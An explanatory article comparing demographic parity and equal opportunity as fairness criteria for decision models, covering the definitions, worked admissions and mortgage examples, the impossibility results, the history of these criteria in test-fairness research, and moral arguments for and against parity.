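# Demographic Parity and Equal Opportunity: What Each Fairness Criterion Requires and Assumes

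## The two criteria and the terms needed to compare them

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are two criteria for judging whether a decision rule treats groups of people fairly. A decision rule is any procedure that uses what an institution knows about a person to reach a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or admit a student. Today the rule is often a statistical model fitted to past cases. Demographic parity requires the rule to select the same share of each group, while equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of the *qualified* members of each group. Much of the dispute over the two criteria is about the word "qualified", because someone has to decide who counts as qualified and keep a record of it.

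Both are group criteria. They compare rates across groups and guarantee nothing to any single applicant.

### Symbols and rates

For example, a university might use a model to choose among applicants from two groups. The *sensitive attribute*, A, is the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups an analyst compares to check fairness. Here, A is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. An analyst can also give every combination of race and sex its own value of A, but the textbook chapter *Classification* warns that this formal step does not address the particular disadvantages that people who belong to several such groups may face.

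The *label*, Y, is the recorded outcome that serves as ground truth. Here, Y = 1 means "qualified for admission"; in lending, it might mean "repaid the loan". The *prediction*, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is the model's yes-or-no output. Many models produce a score and then apply a cut-off to it, in which case Ŷ is the result after the cut-off. Unless otherwise noted, the prediction is also the decision, so Ŷ = 1 means that the university accepts the applicant.

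Studies differ in which outcome they code as 1, so readers have to check. In admissions, 1 is the outcome the applicant wants. In models of loan default or crime, it is usually the bad outcome, in which case a "false positive" harms the person instead of helping them.

The notation P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) stands for the share of people with Ŷ = 1 among those with A = 0; the vertical bar means "among". Four rates recur:

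- The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group whose label is positive: P(Y = 1 | A). The two groups' base rates are p₀ and p₁.
- The *selection rate*, q, is the share of a group that receives a positive prediction: P(Ŷ = 1 | A). The two groups' selection rates are q₀ and q₁.
- The *true positive rate* is the share of people with a positive label who receive a positive prediction: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1).
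- The *false positive rate* is the share of people with a negative label who receive a positive prediction: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0).

### Four criteria

**Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity or independence, is the condition

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The model selects the same share of each group, or q₀ = q₁. The label Y appears nowhere in the formula.

**Equal opportunity** is the condition

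P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

Equal opportunity requires a model to select the same share of each group among people with a positive label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use lending as an example, where people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. The criterion does not constrain how the model treats people who would default.

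**Equalized odds**, also called separation, adds that missing constraint:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Any model that satisfies equalized odds therefore satisfies equal opportunity, but a model can satisfy equal opportunity without satisfying equalized odds.

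**Predictive parity** swaps the places of label and prediction:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 1), for ŷ = 1 and for ŷ = 0.

Predictive parity requires that, among people given the same prediction, the same share of each group has a positive label. Usage varies, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies the term only to positive predictions, using "sufficiency" when the condition covers both positive and negative predictions.

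Two groups' rates are rarely exactly equal in real data, so analysts usually measure the gap. They may take the difference between the rates and allow a small tolerance, or take the ratio, which some authors connect with the four-fifths rule in US discrimination law.

### A worked example

Google's *Fairness*, a set of teaching pages for developers, gives an example with 100 applicants for 20 places. The majority group has 80 applicants, of whom 35 are qualified, and the minority group has 20, of whom 15 are qualified. The base rates are 43.75% and 75%. Two models each fill all 20 places with qualified people but divide the places differently between the groups.

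| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| **Model accepting 14 and 6** | | |
| Selection rate | 14 of 80 = 17.5% | 6 of 20 = 30% |
| True positive rate | 14 of 35 = 40% | 6 of 15 = 40% |
| **Model accepting 16 and 4** | | |
| Selection rate | 16 of 80 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| True positive rate | 16 of 35 ≈ 46% | 4 of 15 ≈ 27% |

The 14-and-6 model satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity, and the 16-and-4 model does the reverse. The models differ in how they allocate only two places, and they are equally accurate, since each admits 20 qualified people and turns away 30. A university that cared only about the quality of its intake would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

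Demographic parity works against the minority in this pool. Minority applicants are more often qualified, so equalizing selection rates moves two places from qualified minority applicants to qualified majority applicants. The formula doesn't determine which group gains, but most of the controversy over the criterion concerns the opposite situation, in which the disadvantaged group has the lower recorded base rate.

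The same numbers can be used to check the other two criteria, equalized odds and predictive parity. Neither model accepts an unqualified applicant, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the 14-and-6 model satisfies equalized odds as well as equal opportunity. For the same reason, both models satisfy predictive parity among accepted applicants, but they don't satisfy it among rejected applicants. Under the 14-and-6 model, 21 of the 66 rejected majority applicants were qualified (32%), compared with 9 of the 14 rejected minority applicants (64%). Under the 16-and-4 model, the shares are 30% and 69%.

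With groups this small, the rates are also sensitive to single decisions. Accepting one more qualified member of the minority group would raise that group's selection rate by five percentage points and its true positive rate by nearly seven. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to the standard practice of computing one such number on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold, because this raises false alarms in small groups and can miss real disparities in large ones. He proposes statistical tests that take group size into account.

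### What a checker has to know

Suppose an outside auditor receives a list showing only the group and decision for each of the 100 applicants. The auditor can confirm that the 16-and-4 model selects 20% of each group, but not that the 14-and-6 model has a true positive rate of 40% in each group. That calculation requires the number of qualified applicants in each group, 35 and 15, including those the university rejected.

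A criterion is *label-free* if someone can check it from predictions and group membership alone. Of the four criteria, only demographic parity is label-free. For this reason, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) considers it especially relevant where reliable ground truth is hard to obtain and a positive decision is desirable, as in employment and credit. The paper recommends equal opportunity for settings such as healthcare, where reasonably accurate records exist and a missed diagnosis is particularly harmful.

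Labels are often missing because the decision itself determines whose outcome is observed. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. Labels that exist only for people who received a positive decision are called *selective labels*. They are not enough to calculate the true positive rate, which also depends on how many of the refused people would have repaid.

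Both criteria require data on group membership, even though demographic parity needs no outcome labels. As Google points out for equal opportunity, nobody can break out rates by group if the dataset has no field for the group, and the same is true of demographic parity. Deleting that field from the model's inputs does not produce either kind of equality. Many ordinary features correlate slightly with the sensitive attribute, and a model can combine them to infer group membership. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where a visit to one website reveals little about a person's sex but a long list of visits may allow a fairly accurate guess.

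All four criteria are also limited because they depend only on the joint statistics of A, Y and Ŷ. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria *oblivious*. Applying them does not involve examining the model's features, how it combines them, or how the data came about.

### Labels and constructs

So far, "qualified" has meant recorded as qualified. The *construct*, Y′, is the quality the decision maker wants to know, and the label is a recorded stand-in for it. The two clearly differ in criminal justice. Courts in the United States use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a person will reoffend, which is the construct. Nobody observes offending directly, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) notes, so developers use rearrest, reconviction or reimprisonment as the label when they train and test these tools.

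In a made-up case, 40 in every 100 people reoffend in each of two groups. The police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other, and make no mistaken arrests. Both groups have a base rate of 40% for the construct, reoffending, but their base rates for the label, rearrest, are 20% and 10%. The groups therefore look different even though they reoffend at the same rate. Recording errors that differ between groups are called *label bias*. They can also hide unfairness. The 2020 paper shows that a tool that appears fair in predicting rearrest may be unfair in predicting reoffending.

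People choose which label a model predicts. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes this point about COMPAS, a widely debated risk assessment tool that predicts rearrest. Its designers, like those of similar tools, could use arrests for violent crime or arrests for any offence, which are more plentiful but less informative about conduct. Even arrests for violent crime are an imperfect measure, since *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime varies with the offender's race.

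In the formulas above, Y means the label. A model that satisfies equal opportunity for the label can still violate it for the construct. Demographic parity uses neither the label nor the construct, so correcting the labels of past cases would not change how closely a given set of decisions meets it.

### Association, effect and path

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) divides fairness criteria into associative and causal ones. The four above are associative. Two quantities are *associated* if knowing one changes the odds of the other. One has an *effect* on the other if intervening to change the first would change the second. Ice cream sales and drownings are associated because both rise in hot weather, but reducing ice cream sales would not prevent drownings.

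Researchers draw causal claims as diagrams. An *arrow* from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second: changing it, while holding every other variable in the diagram fixed, changes the distribution of the second. A *path*, in the sense needed here, is a chain of such arrows that all point the same way. A *causal path* in the discussion of fairness runs from the sensitive attribute to the label or the prediction, for example:

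group membership → school attended → test score → admission.

The school and the test score are *mediators*, variables through which one variable affects another. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, like the hot weather. For instance, higher family income may raise both an applicant's chance of attending a summer course and their grades. Attendance and grades would then be associated even if the course taught nothing.

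The gap between 17.5% and 30% in the admissions example is an association. Differences in schooling, a prejudiced examiner, or a common cause of group membership and test scores could each produce the same two percentages. Causal criteria are meant to distinguish such cases. The best known is *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same had their sensitive attribute been different. Checking it requires a causal model of how the data arose, not just a table of decisions.

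Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and its formula includes no causal claim. People often support it by arguing that group membership has no inherent link to the quality that matters, so unequal rates must have an illegitimate cause. Someone who rejects that argument may still want equal selection rates, for example because they believe every group has an equal claim to the places. Evidence of an inherent link would therefore weaken one argument for demographic parity but would not change its definition.

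### Where the criteria came from

The formulas predate their use in machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, psychologists and educational researchers began to ask whether tests used for hiring and admission discriminated unlawfully. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this research. In 1971 Richard Darlington set out four definitions of a fair test in terms of correlations. The last required zero correlation between group membership and test score. This is a forerunner of demographic parity but slightly weaker, because two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, now called equal opportunity. Robert Linn described predictive parity for positive predictions the same year, without advocating it, and Petersen and Novick considered equalized odds in 1976. The work then largely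 stopped. In 2001 Cole wrote that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

In computer science, *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders and co-authors, 2009) addressed training data in which a biased decision process or inconsistent labelling had created unjustified links between an attribute and the label. A model fitted to such data reproduces the links, so the paper sought accurate models whose predictions are independent of the attribute. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011, published 2012) gave examples showing that statistical parity can hold while individuals still suffer blatant unfairness. It proposed treating similar individuals similarly, according to a publicly agreed measure of similarity for the task, but also showed how to impose parity where a policy of affirmative action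 calls for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) found such a measure hard to obtain in practice and used the recorded outcome instead. They introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity under their present names, 43 years after Cole's version.

The testing researchers had also found that fairness definitions can conflict, which is the central problem in the modern debate. Darlington proved that two leading definitions of his day, neither of them among the four criteria above, cannot both hold unless the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership.

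## When the two criteria can and cannot hold together

Whether a model can satisfy both criteria depends mainly on the base rates, and one equation settles almost every case.

### The selection-rate identity

A model can select people with a positive label and people with a negative one. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, 300 people have a positive label. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% selects 240 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700, or 310 in all. Writing TPR and FPR for the two rates, the general form is

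q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

This holds within any group and for any yes-or-no model, fair or unfair. It can also be written as

q = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

The difference TPR − FPR measures how well the model separates positive labels from negative ones. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a coin toss. The larger the difference, the more closely the model's selection rate follows the base rate.

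A perfect predictor has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, so each group's selection rate q equals its base rate p. It satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity whenever the base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, because a predictor that matches the actual outcome "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

Suppose the university in the earlier example had 50 places instead of 20. A perfect model would admit all 50 qualified applicants, who make up 43.75% of the majority and 75% of the minority. Demographic parity would require the university to admit half of each group, or 40 majority and 10 minority applicants. Since 35 majority and 15 minority applicants are qualified, the university would have to admit at least five unqualified majority applicants and reject at least five qualified minority applicants.

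### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Now suppose that a model satisfies equalized odds, so that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's identity from the other's gives

q₀ − q₁ = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero, which means either the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove the result this way in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*.

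A model with TPR = FPR selects people at the same rate whatever their label, as a lottery does. A lottery that picks 30% of all applicants has a TPR, an FPR and a selection rate of 30% in both groups, so it satisfies both criteria without predicting the label. Accepting everyone or rejecting everyone also satisfies both. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives the equivalent result for scores. If the label has two values and the base rates differ, a score that satisfies both conditions has no power to predict the label.

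This is useful to an auditor who has no labels. If selection rates are equal and the auditor has good reason to think that base rates differ, then either the model is no better than random selection or its error rates differ between the groups. The auditor can't tell which error rate differs, or by how much.

The base rates here are those of the label. In the made-up arrest example, the groups reoffend at the same rate but are rearrested at different rates, so a perfect predictor of reoffending would satisfy demographic parity while a perfect predictor of rearrest would violate it.

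### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can both hold even when base rates differ. This theorem does not rule that out, because its proof relies on equal false positive rates, which equal opportunity does not require.

Let group 1 have the lower base rate, and let both groups have the same TPR and the same selection rate. Then

p₀ × TPR + (1 − p₀) × FPR₀ = p₁ × TPR + (1 − p₁) × FPR₁,

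and solving for group 1's false positive rate gives

FPR₁ = [(p₀ − p₁) × TPR + (1 − p₀) × FPR₀] / (1 − p₁).

This is smallest when the model makes no false positives in group 0, which gives the lower bound

FPR₁ ≥ (p₀ − p₁) × TPR / (1 − p₁).

A smaller share of group 1 has a positive label, so the same TPR yields proportionally fewer true positives. The model has to make up the shortfall by selecting people with a negative label. The minimum false positive rate this requires never exceeds 1, so some combination of rates always satisfies both criteria.

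The equation also gives the gap between the two false positive rates:

FPR₁ − FPR₀ = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR₀) / (1 − p₁).

The gap grows with the difference in base rates and as the model gets better at sorting group 0. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) makes the same point about compatibility, with an example in which both groups have a TPR of 0.6. It adds that demographic parity can also hold alongside equal false positive rates, provided the true positive rates differ.

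### A mortgage example

Bargh and co-authors illustrate these results with a hypothetical bank that receives too many mortgage applications to investigate them all. A model preselects applicants who seem likely to repay on time. The test data cover 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repaid on time (a base rate of 0.33), and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 did (a base rate of 0.10). The table shows three ways the model might perform, which the paper calls operation points.

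| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Point A** | | |
| True positive rate | 600 of 2,000 = 30% | 60 of 200 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 1,200 of 4,000 = 30% | 540 of 1,800 = 30% |
| Selection rate | 1,800 of 6,000 = 30% | 600 of 2,000 = 30% |
| **Point B** | | |
| True positive rate | 1,400 of 2,000 = 70% | 140 of 200 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 1,200 of 4,000 = 30% | 540 of 1,800 = 30% |
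| Selection rate | 2,600 of 6,000 ≈ 43% | 680 of 2,000 = 34% |
| **Point C** | | |
| True positive rate | 1,400 of 2,000 = 70% | 140 of 200 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 400 of 4,000 = 10% | 460 of 1,800 ≈ 25.6% |
| Selection rate | 1,800 of 6,000 = 30% | 600 of 2,000 = 30% |

At point A every rate is equal, but the bank might as well draw lots. Point B satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, but violates demographic parity. (One of the paper's tables prints the young workers' selection rate at B as 0.33. The counts give 0.34, which is the figure in another of its tables.)

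Point C satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Its true positive rate is 0.7, so the lower bound on the young workers' false positive rate is (0.333 − 0.1) × 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.18. The actual rate is higher (0.256) because the experienced workers' false positive rate is 0.10, not zero.

Bargh and colleagues describe point C as favouring young workers because young workers who would not repay on time are more likely to be preselected than experienced workers who would not. That description is reasonable when preselection only leads to a closer look at the application. If the prediction were the final decision, it is doubtful that point C would favour young workers, since more of them would end up with mortgages they could not repay on time.

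### How the conflict shows up in thresholds

Most lenders would reach these operating points by setting a threshold on a score. Suppose the bank's score has three levels. Among people who would repay on time, 60% score high, 30% medium and 10% low. Among those who would not, the shares are 15%, 20% and 65%. These shares are the same in both age groups, so the score works equally well for each.

If the bank preselects all high scorers, the TPR is 60% and the FPR is 15% in both groups, so one threshold satisfies equalized odds. The selection rates are 30% for experienced workers and 19.5% for young workers. The bank could raise the young workers' selection rate to 30% by also preselecting a random half of their medium scorers, which would raise their TPR to 75% and their FPR to 25%. This satisfies demographic parity but violates equal opportunity, because among applicants who would repay, young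 workers now have a better chance of preselection than experienced workers.

To satisfy both criteria at a selection rate of 30%, the bank would have to lower the young workers' TPR back to 60% and raise their FPR to 26.7%. It could do this only by replacing some high-scoring young workers with lower-scoring ones, which would sort young workers less accurately than its score allows. At point C, too, the bank sorts young workers less accurately than the other group, since their FPR is higher at the same TPR. Either the score is less informative about young workers, or the bank ignores some of the information in the score.

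A graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis also shows the conflict. For a given group and selection rate, the possible combinations lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/p, which is −2 for the experienced workers and −9 for the young workers. If the selection rates are equal, the two lines cross only where TPR = FPR = q, which is the lottery. A useful score that works equally well for both groups traces a single curve above that point, and the two lines meet the curve at different points, so the groups have different pairs of error rates.

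Hardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in real credit scores. They used 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They calculated the thresholds that a profit-maximizing lender would choose for Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers under different constraints. Within each group, the equal opportunity threshold fell between the threshold for maximum profit and the threshold for demographic parity. Under the profit-maximizing thresholds, black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters. Under demographic parity, they had an easier time qualifying than other non-defaulters.

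### Allowing a tolerance

A tolerance can remove the conflict when base rates are close. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a bound that shows how much tolerance is needed. For a yes-or-no decision,

selection gap + error-rate gap ≥ |p₀ − p₁| × |TPR − FPR|.

The selection gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates, and the error-rate gap is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR. The bound holds with either group's rates on the right side. If the base rates are 30% and 33% and TPR − FPR is 0.5, the two gaps need to total only 1.5 percentage points, which few auditors would object to. In the mortgage example, the base rates differ by 23 points. At point B, where the error rates are equal, the selection gap has to be 9.3 points. At point C, the total must be at least 14 points based on the experienced workers' rates, and it is actually 15.6.

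Smola and Smola also show how to trade usefulness for a smaller gap. Starting from a model that satisfies equalized odds, a decision maker can give a random share of people the same answer regardless of their scores. If the bank at point B rejected a random half of all applicants, the selection rates would fall to 21.7% and 17%. The gap would halve to 4.7 percentage points, but TPR − FPR would also halve, from 0.4 to 0.2.

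The choice between a difference and a ratio matters here. At point B the young workers' selection rate is 78% of the experienced workers' rate, just short of four-fifths. Rejecting a random half of applicants halves the difference to 4.7 points but leaves the ratio unchanged. Accepting a random half also halves the difference, but it raises the selection rates to 71.7% for experienced workers and 67% for young workers, a ratio of 93%. A bank could therefore pass a four-fifths test by accepting half of its applicants at random and using its score only for the rest.

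*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) gives more reason for optimism about tolerances in general. Its analysis and experiments on five real datasets suggest that allowing a small margin of error often leaves large sets of models that meet three seemingly incompatible constraints at once. But its formula balances false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy rather than selection rates, so it provides little information about how much tolerance demographic parity would need.

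### Adding predictive parity

Predictive parity is the third criterion in the best-known impossibility results. Its condition for positive predictions concerns the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of selected people who have a positive label. The true positives make up p × TPR of the group, and the model selects q of it, so

PPV = p × TPR / q.

If demographic parity and equal opportunity both hold, the two groups have the same TPR and the same q, so the ratio of their PPVs equals the ratio of their base rates. At point C, 1,400 of the 1,800 selected experienced workers would repay on time (78%), compared with 140 of the 600 selected young workers (23%). The PPVs and the base rates both have a ratio of ten to three.

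Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity cannot all hold when base rates differ. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) prove this in *Fairness Metrics* and note that the proof needs only equal true positive rates. The conflict therefore remains when equal opportunity replaces equalized odds, unless the model has no true positives. Even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ.

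Some pairs of criteria are less restrictive, such as demographic parity and equal PPVs, which can both hold if the groups' true positive rates are inversely proportional to their base rates. In the mortgage example, the experienced workers' true positive rate would have to be three-tenths of the young workers', so it could never exceed 30%. Garg and colleagues conclude that such a predictor is of limited use when base rates differ widely.

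Full predictive parity also covers negative predictions, and it can hold alongside demographic parity only if base rates are equal. A group's base rate is the average of the positive-label shares among its selected and rejected members, weighted by the number of people in each set. If those shares and the selection rate are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) proves this using the rules of conditional independence. *Machine learning fairness notions* mistakenly lists a useless predictor as an exception. Among people chosen by lottery, the share with a positive label is the group's base rate, so a lottery violates predictive parity whenever base rates differ.

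When base rates differ between groups, equalized odds and full predictive parity can both hold only if the predictor is perfect. If predictive parity applies only to positive predictions, a model that makes no false positives, such as the university's 14-and-6 model, can also satisfy both.

The public dispute over COMPAS in 2016 arose from this last conflict, as Smola and Smola recount. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that a score cannot meet both standards when base rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly.

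*The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness* (Saravanakumar, 2020), which discusses the three-way result, swaps the formulas for equalized odds and predictive parity in its definitions. It defines equalized odds as independence of the label and the sensitive attribute given the prediction, which is predictive parity. Its later causal arguments use the correct meanings. The paper also credits the three-way theorem to Kleinberg and co-authors, but their theorem was about calibration and error rates, not demographic parity.

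## The case for demographic parity

When base rates differ, a model that makes good use of its information usually can't meet both demographic parity and equal opportunity, so anyone who chooses parity needs a reason. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, note that people rarely defend the criterion explicitly, and they quote a blog post in which Moritz Hardt calls any paper that adopts it as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed". Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, reexamined the objections in the papers by Dwork's and Hardt's groups and found the case against parity "rather weak". He argues that parity plays a distinctive role in thinking about fairness, but he treats it as one consideration to balance against others.

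### When nobody has a trustworthy label

Demographic parity can be checked without knowing the correct label for each case, which matters most when no correct labels are available. For example, a website that wants to train a filter for abusive comments has no record of which comments are abusive, so it pays several people to label each comment and combines their votes.

In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) study how to combine such votes fairly. They chose demographic parity partly because they can estimate it without the true labels. For the website, the selection rate is the share of comments the combined vote marks as abusive, and the sensitive attribute could be whether a comment mentions a group that suffers discrimination.

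The paper proves that a large crowd can cancel out its members' biases if enough of them are competent. As the number of annotators grows, the gap between the groups in the combined labels converges exponentially fast to the gap in the true labels. Under majority voting, if the competent annotators are right at least 75% of the time and the others may always be wrong, more than two-thirds of the crowd must be competent.

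A majority vote among a few annotators can amplify a bias they share. Suppose that, on borderline comments, each annotator independently marks as abusive 60% of those that mention the group and 50% of the rest. The gap is 10 percentage points for each annotator, about 15 for a majority vote of three, and about 23 for a majority vote of nine.

The paper's remedy, an algorithm called FairCrowd, starts from the estimated probability that a comment is abusive. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule marks a comment as abusive when this probability is at least one half. FairCrowd raises the threshold for one group and lowers it for the other, just enough to bring the gap within a chosen tolerance. The smaller group's threshold moves further, so if the groups make up 20% and 80% of the comments, the thresholds might be 0.7 and 0.45.

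Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on simulated data and on three real datasets: crowd workers' guesses about whether 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data would reoffend, 5,000 comments labelled for toxicity, and 50,000 labelled for hate speech. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalizes missed positives and false positives. FairCrowd generally scored higher than an earlier method that flips labels until the gap closes, especially when the tolerance was small, though it was only competitive on the hate speech data. Tightening the tolerance usually lowered the score, but the score stayed stable at every tolerance with majority voting on the COMPAS data.

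FairCrowd can run without true labels, but the researchers needed them to calculate F1 scores and to fit one of the voting rules they compared. A user without true labels could confirm that the gap had closed, but not that the annotators had caused the gap. If comments that mention the group really are abusive more often, closing the gap adds errors. Being easy to check is therefore a reason to use parity only when the user already has grounds for wanting equal rates.

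### When the labels repeat the past

Past discrimination can be a reason to require demographic parity. Around 1980, St George's, a medical school in London, developed a program to do the first screening of applicants. According to Foulds and Pan, the school adjusted the program until its results had a correlation of more than 90% with the selection panel's scores. Because it imitated the panel, the program made women and members of racial minorities less likely to get an interview.

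Suppose that 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would make good doctors, but the panel interviewed 40 men and 20 women. If the label records the panel's decision, a model that copies the panel perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% for both sexes. It satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds even though it repeats the panel's discrimination. It violates demographic parity because it selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women.

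Unequal selection rates do not prove that the panel discriminated, because the men and women who applied might have differed in ability. Foulds and Pan accept this, and say that the possibility of biased labelling doesn't make perfect parity the right target. They conclude only that methods for narrowing the gap can be useful where labels depend on subjective judgement, such as whether a CV matches a job. How often real labels are biased is an empirical question.

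### When accurate labels reflect injustice

A better label would solve the problem at St George's. Some defenders of parity would still object to a model that predicted perfectly who will do well, because they think predicting an outcome doesn't settle who should get a place. Foulds and Pan illustrate this with a metaphor that President Lyndon Johnson used in 1965. One of two runners has shackles on his legs. When the judges stop the race, he has covered ten yards and his opponent fifty. If they remove the shackles and let the race continue, he is still forty yards behind. Someone could accurately predict that his opponent will win, but the judges would still have to decide how to make the race fair.

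Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, identify what this argument must assume. They distinguish between a person's innate potential, their realized abilities at the time of the decision (the construct), and the measurements that an employer or lender sees. *Measurement bias* distorts how abilities are measured. *Life's bias* covers everything that turns equal potential into unequal abilities.

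In one example, credit records show women repaying loans less often than men. If lenders have been more tolerant of men's late payments, the records contain measurement bias. If women are more often single parents and therefore find it harder to repay, the records are accurate, and the difference comes from life's bias.

An earlier framework recommended parity only where groups have equal abilities and measurement bias makes them look different. Hertweck and colleagues extend it by appealing to responsibility. People are not responsible for a lender's uneven record-keeping or for the circumstances into which they were born. If a decision maker should correct for uneven record-keeping, it seems they should also correct for circumstances of birth, at least where those are unjust. The resulting rule is to enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either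 measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

This argument assumes equal innate potential, which is one version of the "we're all equal" assumption. The parity formula itself does not require that assumption. Whether life's bias is unjust depends on the theory of justice used. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust if the people affected are not responsible for them. On another view, parents who read their children bedtime stories do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage.

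The political philosopher John Rawls gives parity only qualified support. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) recounts a proof that parity is a form of Rawls's equality of opportunity. But as Hertweck and colleagues read him, Rawls accepts inequalities that reflect people's natural abilities and motivation, as long as these inequalities are not influenced by social class at birth and the institutions that produce them do the most for the least advantaged.

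Hertweck and colleagues then reject their own rule. They imagine a painful, life-shortening congenital disorder to which two groups are equally prone by nature. Discrimination has kept mothers in one group poor and living near polluting factories, so their children have the disorder more often. Treatment during pregnancy prevents it but leaves the child with recurrent migraines. Doctors using a perfect test would recommend treatment more often in the disadvantaged group, which violates parity. Because the groups have equal potential and injustice caused the difference, the rule requires parity. But enforcing parity would mean leaving a sick child untreated or treating a healthy one, and nobody would be better off.

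This example depends on the treatment benefiting only people who have the disorder. Hertweck and colleagues argue that goods most applicants want, such as loans and university places, can also harm the people who get them. A student may be admitted to a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole returns to prison with a worse record. The argument from injustice is therefore more convincing for a job interview, which rarely harms anyone, than for a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

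### Equal claims and representation

Parity may also be appropriate where there has been no injustice. In another example from Hertweck and colleagues, rescue drones search for people after a flood. A drone is more likely to save someone in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a model that maximizes the number of rescues sends most drones to the city. One group lives mainly in the city and the other mainly in the suburbs, because each mildly prefers neighbours from its own group. As a result, members of the mostly urban group are ten times as likely to survive as members of the other.

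The paper argues that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so group membership should not change a person's chances. It acknowledges that the best policy would balance equal chances against the number of lives saved, and describes the rescue example as less robust than the medical one. Its case for parity doesn't rely on past discrimination or on equal innate potential.

A claim to rescue belongs to each individual. Representation is different, because only a whole student body or workforce can be representative. A group's share of the people selected is

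share of applicants × (group's selection rate / overall selection rate),

so it matches the group's share of applicants exactly when the group's selection rate equals the overall rate. Bargh and colleagues point out that parity is therefore equivalent to *demographic population representativity*, a measure that some legal frameworks recommend. In the first section's admissions example, the minority made up 20% of the applicants, and the 16-and-4 model gave it 20% of the places. Parity does nothing about who applies. If few members of a group apply, few will get in.

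Representation can matter even when no one is competing for places. Foulds and Pan describe a career-advice system, trained on social media data, that disproportionately recommended computer science and executive jobs to boys, and nursing, customer service and homemaking to girls. There is no label for the career that a girl ought to hear about. Part of the harm is the stereotyping itself, which affects girls as a group, and a parity constraint reduced it.

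*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) traces parity to "collectivist egalitarianism" and lists the standard objections that it ignores merit and reduces efficiency. Someone who values representation for its own sake can concede both points and still support parity, because their argument doesn't depend on the groups being equally qualified.

### Meeting the rate with the wrong people

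Parity constrains what share of each group a decision maker selects, but not which members. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) gives an example in which an algorithm accepts 80% of men by its usual rule and a random 80% of women. Suppose that 80 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women are qualified, and that the algorithm identifies the qualified men perfectly. All 80 men it accepts are qualified, but only about 64 of the 80 women are. An employer could later cite the women's poorer results as a reason to hire fewer of them.

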